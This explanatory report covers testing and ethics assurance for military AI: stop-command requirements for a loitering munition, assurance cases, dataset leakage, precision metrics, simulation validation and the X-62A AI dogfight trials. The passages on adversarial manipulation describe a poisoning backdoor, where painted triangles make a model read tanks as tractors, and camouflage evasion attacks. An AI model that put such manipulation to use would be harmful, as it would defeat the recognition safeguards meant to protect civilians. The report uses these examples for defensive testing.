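A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it when it doesn't behave as intended. The ability to disengage or deactivate it can become an ordinary engineering requirement.

| Part of the requirement | Wording for the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| Command | The operator presses "stop" at any time up to four seconds before impact |
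| Response | The munition leaves its dive, makes its warhead safe and flies to a ditching area chosen before launch |
| Time | It begins to pull away within one second |
| Reliability | It does all of this at least 99% of the time |
| Conditions | Up to 15 kilometres from the operator, by day and night, under the jamming the army expects |
| Lost contact | After five seconds without contact, it breaks off on its own |
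| Pass mark | 299 trials in a row without a failure |

The response needs this much detail because "stop" could mean several things. A munition that only switches off its motor would fall on whatever is below while still armed.

The pass mark is based on the chance that a munition that obeys exactly 99% of the time would get through *n* independent trials without a failure. That chance is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. A munition that obeyed less often would be even less likely to succeed in every trial, so after 299 successes and no failures the testers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 99%. They could instead plan from the start to run 473 trials and allow one failure, but they can't extend a 299-trial test after seeing a failure.

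A munition that obeyed the stop command 99.5% of the time would exceed the 99% requirement, yet it would fail the 299-trial test more than three times in four. If the army accepted 90% reliability, 29 clean trials would be enough. The choice between 90% and 99% is therefore partly about money, but it also determines how often a stop command may fail when a school bus is in the way. Testers would probably run most of the trials on a bench with the real radio and flight computer, and the rest in flight. They would also need to vary the distance, terrain and jamming, because 299 successes in one quiet field would be weak evidence that the command works in a valley full of jammers.

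Writing the requirement down also shows that its parts conflict. If jamming begins six seconds before impact, the rule on lost contact takes effect with one second left, too late for the munition to pull out. The army could shorten the five-second delay, but then a brief loss of signal would abort legitimate attacks, and an enemy could protect its tanks with a cheap jammer. Setting the figures in the table therefore means deciding how much effectiveness to give up for the ability to stop an attack, a choice that is not apparent from the phrase "possessing the ability to disengage".

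Even a perfect result in tests of the stop command would cover only part of the principle. The command helps only if a person notices the problem, so it would not stop a munition that mistakes a harvester for a target and dives at it while the operator is watching something else. To cover "detect and avoid", the programme would need further requirements, for example that the munition breaks off its attack when its sensors give conflicting readings. These requirements are harder to test because recognition software often assigns high confidence scores to its wrong identifications.

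### Assurance cases

A programme that follows this method for all five principles will end up with dozens of requirements, test reports and other documents. An assurance case can connect them. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular claim is true. The team came from the CDAO and two research organisations that work for the government, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

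The framework begins with the claim that the whole system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, will achieve its purpose "without introducing unacceptable risks". The developers write a plan for supporting that claim, gather evidence, build the argument and take it through approval gates. After fielding, they have to keep the argument and evidence up to date because the system or its surroundings may change.

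For the munition, a smaller claim might be that an operator can stop an attack up to four seconds before impact. The argument would have four steps: the radio delivers the command, the flight computer obeys it, the airframe can pull out of a dive from that height, and the screen shows the operator enough to know that stopping is necessary. The 299 trials support the first three steps but provide no evidence for the fourth. This gap might go unnoticed in a test report, but an assurance case would make it visible.

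Kapusta and colleagues propose a framework that combines checks now carried out by separate offices. In their example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts while a cybersecurity team looks for familiar software flaws. Neither group considers that an enemy could cause a dangerous movement by putting a specially designed patch in front of the robot's camera, so the robot passes both reviews with that weakness. The team expects the framework to make fielding faster as well as safer, because the same evidence can support several claims.

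The framework's process draws on the five ethical principles, and its evidence can include records of ethical compliance. The paper defines harm broadly, as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the mission. But it doesn't rank those harms or specify what makes a risk unacceptable, and it leaves templates and examples to future work. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. The framework is meant to give confidence even to people who are "subjected to the system". That makes sense for a hospital scheduling tool, but villagers under a loitering munition will never see the case, so officials have to decide on their behalf how much risk is acceptable.

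The usual worry about assurance cases is that the people who write them want the system to be approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. A case for an autonomous weapon could go wrong in the same way, particularly when the programme is late. Having outsiders challenge the argument and requiring its writers to list the evidence that would change their minds both help.

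### How Britain and Australia do it

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets out Britain's rules. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability, which differ somewhat from the American ones. The wording on harm is easier to apply to weapons than the American term "equitable", because a requirement to mitigate unintended harm leads directly to cases like the tractors and the bus. Human-centricity also requires a team to consider the system's effects, good and bad, on everyone it touches.

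JSP 936 treats ethics mainly as a risk to manage. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and record what they do about them, and each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee the work. If the munition team ignored the harvester problem, it would be clearer in Britain which official should have asked about it. The American manual puts more weight on operational test results. Neither document sets a pass mark for ethical performance, so a British team would still have to write its own equivalent of the stop-command table.

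*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a non-binding Australian research report by Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia, grew out of a 2019 workshop with participants from the military, government, industry and universities. Teams using the method consider who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, why anyone should trust it, whether its use is lawful, and how it records its actions. They get a checklist and a risk matrix, and larger programmes also write a legal and ethical assurance plan. Each row of the matrix lists an issue, the planned action, a deadline, a responsible person, and the risk "to the project objectives" if the team does nothing. That risk is an odd focus for an ethics tool, because the main objection to hitting a clinic is the harm to the people inside.

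In 2022 Tara Roberson and colleagues published a case study in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* that applied the method to Athena AI. This Australian software labels objects in drone and other sensor footage, including protected ones such as hospitals, so that the people choosing targets can avoid them. It is a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon, but it raises the same question of how to turn an ethical aim into something measurable. Stephen Bornstein, who co-wrote the article, headed the company behind Athena, so the study is better evidence that willing developers can use the method than that it would restrain unwilling ones.

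The matrix would also need to be accompanied by performance measurements. For an aid like Athena, the most important is probably recall on protected objects, meaning, for example, the share of real hospitals that it labels as hospitals. A developer could fill in every row of the matrix without measuring this. False hospital labels are a nuisance and may let some lawful targets escape, but a missed hospital is much worse, because an operator who has learned to rely on the labels may read a missing one as permission to strike.

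### Scoring ethical performance directly

Some researchers want to go further and measure how ethically a system performs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme for this called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). In December 2024, DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. They are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons.

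The contractors use computer models to generate many versions of a scenario and make them progressively harder. A lone tank in a desert would be an easy case. The case gets harder if the tank parks beside a house, and harder again if people are moving inside the house and the commander's orders did not foresee this. A system that copes with the first situation and fails the third would have a readiness level between them. This would be more informative than a single percentage, since a commander could compare the level with the conditions they expect where they plan to use the weapon. DARPA's 2024 announcements describe the design but give no results.

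One objection to scores like these is that they only measure how far a weapon agrees with the people who designed the test. In an invented example, two weapons go through the same set of simulated battles. Weapon A destroys nine tanks and hits one civilian car, while weapon B destroys six tanks and hits no cars. If the score is the number of tanks minus a penalty for each car, A wins with a penalty of two and B wins with a penalty of four. The designers therefore decide which weapon counts as more ethical when they set the penalty, and reporting the score to a decimal place may make their opinion look like a finding.

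The objection is correct about the penalty, but the scores are still useful. A third weapon, C, that destroys five tanks and hits two cars does worse than A whatever the penalty is, so anyone who cares about either tanks or civilians can agree on that ranking. Designers can publish their penalties and show how the results change across a range of them. They can also ask lawyers, officers and people from outside the military to judge the same scenarios separately, and report where the answers differ. Some items do not depend on the designers' judgment. For example, deliberately attacking a marked ambulance on medical duty breaks the law of war, and a simulation can count how often a weapon dives at one.

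The choice of scenarios is harder to fix. If the designers never thought of harvesters, adjusting the penalties won't reveal the problem. Once a score decides whether a weapon gets fielded, contractors will tune their products to the published scenarios, so testers would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. For now, separate figures for tanks destroyed, civilian objects hit and stop commands obeyed seem more useful to a decision-maker than a single combined ethics score.

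### Whether the principles still bind programmes

In September 2025 the Department of Defense still promised on its *Responsible AI* web page, "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the five principles. GAO's survey from that summer makes this hard to accept at face value, because a project with no matching requirement may be aligned with the principles, but that would be hard to show.

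Official support has weakened since then. The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the name the administration now uses for the Pentagon, never mentions the five principles. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to remove. The strategy's own list of blockers is a little narrower. It includes test and evaluation, certification and contracting, while Responsible AI is covered separately, under a heading that includes the phrase "Hard-Nosed Realism". Listing testing as a blocker may affect the principles more than the heading does, because the manual requires someone to evaluate them during testing. The strategy also orders the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, and it creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements.

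The June 2026 White House memorandum ordered a new Directive 3000.09. It also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The rescission did not cancel the five principles, which rest on the defence secretary's 2020 memorandum.

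No published order appears to have withdrawn the principles or the manual. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the Pentagon's approach to implementing the principles, and treated the chief AI officer as the official in charge of it. Formally, a programme that the manual covers must still evaluate the principles and demonstrate alignment with them in its test strategy. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. The law requires operational testing of major weapons, but the clauses on ethics are Pentagon policy, so the new board could probably waive them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for the programmes that office oversees.

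The toolkit is less binding. The manual refers programmes to it for specifics but does not require them to complete any particular assessment, so a programme could ignore most of it and argue that it had shown alignment in some other way. The toolkit also needs staff to maintain it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. EconoTimes reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished in April. By October the department had a "Super Intelligence Office", which appears to be the CDAO under a new name. Its announcement, carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), said that "existing operational programs" would continue, though an ethics toolkit may not count as one.

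S. 4697, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, defines the Pentagon's ethical principles as those adopted in February 2020, "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the bill became law with that wording, a defence secretary could not change the statutory definition by rewriting the 2020 memorandum.

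## Testing the trained model and its data

Testers have to find out how well the loitering munition's recogniser tells tanks from tractors. They can learn a lot before any flight test by running the trained model on stored images that people have already labelled. A computer can score thousands of images overnight, but the score means little if the images are unrepresentative or the labels are wrong.

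### Four datasets

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing divides the images into four sets:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it during training to check progress and choose settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Shows what the model can and can't do once training is complete | Developers and testers |
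| Independent test | Testers use it to judge how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

"Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in "verification and validation".

The first three sets may all come from the same source, for example photographs from two American training ranges. The independent test set must share no images with them. It must represent real operations and include both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. For the munition, the testers might hold back winter pictures from another country, some of them showing decoys. The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

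Developers who can see a test set will adapt to it, even if they never train on it. Suppose they build 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and score them all on the same 1,000 images. Luck will typically move each score by about one percentage point. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average. The developers then pick that version and report its score, although it is no better than the other 19. On new images, it would score about 90%.

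The independent set becomes less useful in the same way, only more slowly. If testers report that the model mistook snow-covered harvesters for tanks, and the developers fix this, those harvester pictures have influenced the model and can no longer provide an independent check. The manual suggests adding to the independent set over time, which also helps with this problem.

### How leakage inflates a score

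Leakage means that information about the test images reaches the model during training. The simplest form is the same picture appearing in both the training and test sets, but near-duplicates cause a similar problem. A drone that films a parked tank for one minute at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 almost identical pictures. If a programme splits them randomly between the two sets, the model can get the test frames right by memorising that tank in that field. The manual's ban on common images does not clearly prevent this, since two consecutive frames are different images. Splitting the data by vehicle, place and day is safer.

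A network can also learn to identify a vehicle from the background of an image. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle was evidently distinctive, and similar enough in the training and test images for the network to rely on it.

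Shaya also tested how well a network handles new scenes, using ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. When Shaya blanked out the surroundings in both training and testing, the score in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background was therefore misleading the network, though most of the loss remained after it was removed. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, had raised the possibility that backgrounds were misleading networks.

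These figures probably overstate the danger for the munition, which only has to tell armoured vehicles from everything else, an easier task than choosing among 40 types, some of them similar cars. But a programme that reported only the 96.8% would have had no warning of the fall. Testing with the vehicle blanked out takes little effort, and any programme with access to the training data could do it.

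### What testers need from the contract

Testers cannot look for leakage without seeing the training images, and these often belong to the contractor. The Department of Defense manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers are supposed to help shape the contract so that it covers:

- the training and validation datasets
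- the trained model, including its structure and its weights
- the training method and the settings the developers chose
- the developer's computing environment and records of successive versions
- documents on the safety of the system and its software

Testers who have the model itself can also run it on their independent test set without showing the contractor the images. They should also have the version that will run on the munition's small onboard computer, because compressing a model to fit can change its outputs.

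Testers also get the data cards and model cards that the manual requires. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that a data card record who collected the data, when and why, what the labels mean, how the developers altered the data, whether any of it is synthetic, and its known limits. If the card shows that every photograph was taken between May and September, testers would know to test the model on snowy scenes. Testers still need the data itself, because the card won't show that an annotator mislabelled 50 harvesters as tanks.

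The guidebook warns that standard contract clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and that those on "software" may not cover the trained model. Contractors may also regard their synthetic images as valuable intellectual property. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the programme can see what access would cost. The programme has to do this before awarding the contract, because a contractor who has already won the work has little reason to sell access cheaply.

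### Accuracy, precision and recall

When a recogniser decides whether an object is a target, there are four possible outcomes. It can detect a real target (a true positive, TP), detect something that is not a target (a false positive, FP), correctly ignore a non-target (a true negative, TN) or miss a real target (a false negative, FN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
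- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are real targets.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the model detects.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that the model wrongly detects.

Suppose the munition's search area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The recogniser has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it detects 95 of the targets and mistakes 99 of the 9,900 other objects for targets. The table compares these results with those from a balanced test set, in which half the objects are targets.

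| | Search area: 100 targets in 10,000 | Balanced set: 5,000 targets in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 95 | 4,750 |
| Missed targets | 5 | 250 |
| False detections | 99 | 50 |
| Non-targets correctly ignored | 9,801 | 4,950 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 49.0% | 99.0% |

The model is the same in both columns, but its precision falls from 99% to 49% because the search area gives it many more chances to make a false detection.

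Precision is the figure most relevant to distinction. If the munition dives at one of its 194 detections at random, there is a 51% chance that the object is not a lawful target. The law sets no minimum precision, and some of the 99 false detections may be rocks or wrecks, so a lawyer would also want to know what they are. If most are tractors with people in them, a soldier probably could not lawfully launch the munition there without another safeguard.

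Recall matters mainly to the army, because missing a tank is a military loss, not a breach of distinction. The false-positive rate is the risk to an average non-target, which is 1% here, although the risk for harvesters may be much higher. Accuracy is close to useless, because a program that never detected anything would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly, or 99%, slightly better than the recogniser's 98.96%.

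A balanced test set is still worth having. Its 5,000 targets give a much firmer estimate of recall than 100 would. The mistake is to quote its precision as if it applied in the field. Testers can instead take the recall and the false-positive rate from the test and calculate precision for the place where the army plans to use the weapon. If *p* is the share of objects there that are targets:

Precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

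If the area held 100 targets and only 100 other objects, the same munition would have a precision of 99%. Reaching even 90% in the original search area would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 940 instead of 1 in 100. Confirming such a low rate takes many more test images. The calculation also assumes that the recogniser's error rates are the same in the field as in the test, which Shaya's results give good reason to doubt.

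Testers also need to know whether the 1% error rate is per frame or per object, because the munition films each object many times as it circles. If one misclassified frame is enough to trigger an attack, and the recogniser makes unrelated errors on 1% of frames, a tractor that appears in 50 frames has about a 40% chance of triggering one. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

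The guidebook warns against choosing a model by a generic combined score such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 treats the two as equally important, so a model with 49% precision and 95% recall gets the same score as one with 95% precision and 49% recall. The second misses about half the tanks, but only one in twenty of its detections is wrong. The guidebook also warns about contractors' incentives. In its example, developers of a chemical-attack detector who are rewarded only for catching attacks will probably build one that raises too many false alarms to be usable. A contractor whose bonus depended on the share of tanks found would have the same reason to neglect errors such as mistaking tractors for tanks.

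### The gap between labels and law

In the example above, somebody had labelled 100 objects as lawful targets, but real datasets have labels for what things look like, such as "tank" or "person with rifle".

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The footage was private, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The best one approached an average precision of 30% out of a possible 100%. This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The detectors had little or no training on military images, so a defence contractor's model should do better. But the test's only labels were "person" and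 "vehicle", and "vehicle" covered both T-72 tanks and civilian vans. Those labels were reasonable for comparing detectors trained on civilian images, but they meant a detector could have scored 100% without being able to tell a tank from a van.

Better labels make the gap fairly small for tanks, because a tank is a military objective by its nature, but the gap remains much larger for people. A person with a rifle may be an enemy soldier, a police officer or a herder guarding animals. The law of war protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The same person with the same rifle can therefore be a lawful target at one time and protected an hour later, and may look the same in a photograph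 both times.

More labels would only partly solve this. An annotator who sees a still picture of someone lying beside a rifle often can't tell whether the person is a sniper or a wounded soldier. If the annotator guesses, the model learns to imitate the guesses, and a test score of 99% would mean that it imitates them well. The Department of Defense guidebook includes a question about whether the labels cover everything that matters to the mission, and a lawyer could use it to demand labels for protected people and objects. But neither this question nor the manual's testing rules provide a specific test for recognising surrender or injury.

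Three kinds of proposal would narrow the gap:

- Developers can add labels for visible signs of protection, such as a red cross, a white flag or raised hands, and testers can measure recall on each of them separately. This helps only when there is a sign and the camera can see it.
- States can restrict what autonomous weapons may attack. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended ruling out those that target people, as Human Rights Watch does, and limiting others, for example to objects that are military by nature.
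- Engineers can make the weapon break off or ask a person when it detects something doubtful, such as people beside a tank. This works only if the weapon notices the doubtful thing.

Restricting the types of target a weapon can attack would probably help most, because it removes the hardest judgments instead of trying to automate them. Some would remain even for a munition that attacks only tanks, because the model would still label a vehicle "tank" while its crew was climbing out with their hands up.

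### Testing for unfamiliar conditions

Ordinary test sets mostly measure average performance under familiar conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook concentrates on performance outside those conditions, and states that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible for many AI components". Standard statistical test plans assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

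The guidebook's advice is not binding. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* refers readers to the guidebook because formally approved policy "is not yet available". The advice still matters for the senior review. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides about the guidebook by Jordan and Sparrow (2025), lists poor data, sensitivity to small changes and bad worst-case behaviour among the ways a model can cause the unintended engagements that Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent.

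**Coverage of conditions.** Testers begin by listing the conditions that might vary. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road networks, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle among the differences that make vehicle detectors perform worse in a new region. Four seasons, five terrains, three levels of light, four kinds of camouflage and five altitudes make 1,200 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the guidebook, reduces the work by testing every pair of conditions at least once, which takes 25 well-chosen combinations in this example. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as snow, dusk and netting.

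Published scores often don't show how well a model will work in unfamiliar conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of detecting landmines from drones and ground robots, points out that many datasets in its field do not separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions, so their users can't tell which detectors would work on new terrain.

**Out-of-distribution inputs.** Testers can show the model things its developers left out of the training data, such as a type of harvester sold only in one country, and count how often it mistakes them for tanks. The guidebook also describes a safeguard called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the model during use and switches to a simpler, more dependable fallback when the input looks unfamiliar. The munition's fallback could be to break off the attack.

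The monitor also needs testing. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applied the same outlier test to several separately trained instances of a radar classifier. The test flagged 48% of 1,345 images as unfamiliar with one instance and 92% with another, although the classifiers identified the vehicles in those images very well on average. If a munition's monitor varied this much, it might make the munition abandon half its attacks on correctly identified targets or nearly all of them, depending on which training run produced its model. Testers therefore have to test the monitor together with the exact model that the army will field.

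**Bias.** If tanks appear in nearly every training picture, the model may report tanks that are not there. The guidebook calls this "giraffing", because an image recogniser trained on too many pictures of giraffes will detect them in pictures that contain none. Besides comparing error rates, testers can count what is in the training data to look for such imbalances. Bias is hardest to detect when nobody recorded the relevant difference. If the labels do not distinguish locally built tractors from imported ones, the average error rate will hide a high error rate on the local ones.

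**Adversarial manipulation.** The Department of Defense manual requires tests against data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data, and evasion, in which an enemy tries to fool the finished model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports an evasion attack in which camouflage designed to fool detectors cut one detector's average precision from 99.5% to 38.2% in digitally edited pictures. Poisoning is harder to catch with a test set. If an enemy adds training pictures in which tanks with a small painted triangle are labelled as tractors, the model could learn to mistake any tank with a triangle for a tractor, yet still score perfectly on a test set without triangles.

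The guidebook recommends looking for such weaknesses with automated searches in which each result determines the next test. A search might start with a picture of a tractor and keep changing the light, angle and mud on the bodywork in whichever direction raises the model's score for "tank". This finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it does not show how often they would occur in the field, so testers need both methods. The search tools also need a simulation that has been checked against reality.

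Another method, metamorphic testing, does not need labels, so testers can use it on thousands of unlabelled drone images. They make a change that should not affect the model's answer, such as rotating an aerial photograph, and count how often the answer changes. But a model that always mistakes harvesters for tanks would pass, because its answers are consistent.

### Camouflage as a test case

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage, which any army should expect, affects a detector of military vehicles. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs without camouflage and 303 with real foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Mean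 average precision, which averages results over the types of vehicle and also depends on how exactly the detector locates each vehicle, fell from 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage to 56.8 with it.

The team tried to repair the detector without collecting new photographs of camouflaged vehicles. When they used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so much of the improvement came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Performance on vehicles without camouflage stayed about the same.

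The test pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained fairly easy to see. The detector mainly had difficulty telling similar types apart, and mistaking one enemy tank for another would matter little in an attack. Camouflage could also make it miss vehicles seen from the air. The study did not measure how often the detector mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, which a lawyer would most want to know.

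Stein and colleagues also scored each kind of camouflage separately, and the repair worked better for some than for others. The score rose from 54.1 to 74.2 for foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 for netting, but fell from 75.4 to 70.9 for multi-spectral camouflage. The drop is small enough to be chance, since results varied between training runs. If the drop is real, an army that updated its recogniser to handle foliage would have made it slightly worse against a better-equipped enemy using multi-spectral camouflage, and the overall score would not have shown this.

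## Testing the whole weapon and deciding how much testing is enough

A weapon can perform badly even if its recogniser identifies every stored image correctly. Suppose the munition's small computer takes 0.3 seconds to process each picture. In a dive at 50 metres per second, the munition travels 15 metres between results, so it may detect too late that a bus has pulled up beside the tank. Testers find faults like this only when they run the recogniser, computer, radio and airframe together.

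Testers can't test the whole weapon in every situation. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of conditions. The guidebook, which is advice and not binding policy, recommends starting with cheap methods that cover many conditions crudely, then using the results to choose a few expensive trials that reproduce particular conditions accurately.

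### From simulation to the range

Most of the test coverage comes from simulation. Testers run the munition's actual software in a simulated world, much faster than real time if the software allows it. They might simulate 100,000 missions overnight and learn that the munition tends to leave its five-kilometre square when strong wind coincides with jamming. The simulation can't reveal problems that depend on something its makers left out, such as mud on the lens.

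Next, testers can run the simulation at normal speed with the real flight computer connected. This bench test would expose the 0.3-second delay, which might not appear in a simulation on a powerful office computer.

In a mixed trial, a real aircraft flies over an empty range while computers send it simulated targets or threats. The Pentagon calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people using simulated equipment. The munition could dive in real wind at a tank and a bus that exist only in its video feed. Testers could repeat the dive fifty times without endangering anyone, but an artificial bus may be easier to recognise than a real one.

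Testers can also fly the software on a substitute aircraft before the weapon is ready. The Department of Defense guidebook describes moving from simulated physics to small drones and then to a converted fighter. A substitute shows how the software makes decisions in real flight, but it turns and dives differently from the final weapon, so timing results may not transfer.

On the range, the weapon observes real objects through its own camera. In developmental trials, the test team decides where to put the old tanks and tractors. In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in an exercise, alongside other units and against people playing the enemy. These trials are the most realistic but also the slowest and most expensive, so militaries run few of them.

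This sequence saves money, but testers may miss problems that the simulation leaves out. If the simulation does not include harvesters, for example, farmland will look easy, and testers will use their scarce live flights elsewhere. They should therefore reserve some flights for randomly chosen conditions, including ones where the simulation predicts no trouble.

### Checking the simulation against reality

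Pentagon rules require a simulation to be verified and validated, as the weapon itself must be, and then accredited before officials rely on it. Validating a simulation means comparing its results with the real world. An official accredits the simulation for a specific use, so approval to study navigation in high wind would not cover recognition in snow.

A simulation can match the average result of live flights and still underestimate how often the weapon fails. Suppose the munition must recognise its target at least 600 metres away, to leave the operator time to press "stop". The average recognition distance is 800 metres both in simulation and in live flights, but the standard deviation (how widely the distances vary) is 50 metres in simulation and 200 metres in reality. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated munition recognises its target too late about once in 30,000 flights,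 and the real one about once in six. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends comparing the variability as well as the mean.

Testers should record the simulation's predictions before flight tests, and include conditions its makers never used to adjust it. Otherwise the tests may only confirm that the simulation fits the data its makers already had. When live results disagree with a large batch of simulated ones, the guidebook says the simulation is probably flawed. Testers then have to repair it and rerun the earlier tests. According to the guidebook, government-owned simulations are also preferable because a developer has an interest in the results.

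Predictions of rare failures are the hardest to validate. If the simulation predicts one wrong dive in 100,000, no affordable number of live flights can confirm it. Testers can instead check the parts separately, for example how the radio signal fades and how the airframe responds to gusts, and rely on the simulation to combine them. This works fairly well for the airframe, because engineers understand the physics, but less well for the recogniser, because no physical law predicts how it will respond to a slightly different picture.

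### The AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, shows how this sequence works in practice. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses it for research, and in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI programs called "agents" controlled it in dogfights. It is a testbed, so these flights were not a step towards fielding the X-62A itself.

The agents learned by trial and error in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots there, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before live flights, and flew the agents only once they routinely behaved safely in simulation.

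In the first flights, from late 2022, the real aircraft fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. The pilots found the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that later flights were immediately safer and more precise.

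In autumn 2023 the AI fought F-16s flown by people. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones, including nose-to-nose encounters. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed, which would put them just over a second apart.

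Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI with an independent switch, but never had to during the dogfights. A pilot with only a second to react could have done little, so safety must have depended heavily on limits set beforehand. The X-62A also has a safety trip system, which an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits with letting the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that immature software could perform poorly in this aircraft without putting it or its crew at real risk. His testers also checked whether the agents followed the rules that human pilots must follow.

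The Air Force has not disclosed who won the dogfights, so the public evidence is mostly about how to test such software safely. Researchers on a later missile-evasion project, Have Remy, wanted to know whether training in simulation carried over to flight. They did not set out to measure combat success, since in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped, as Aerospace America explains. An air force buying such a system would also need to know how often the aircraft survives when escape is possible.

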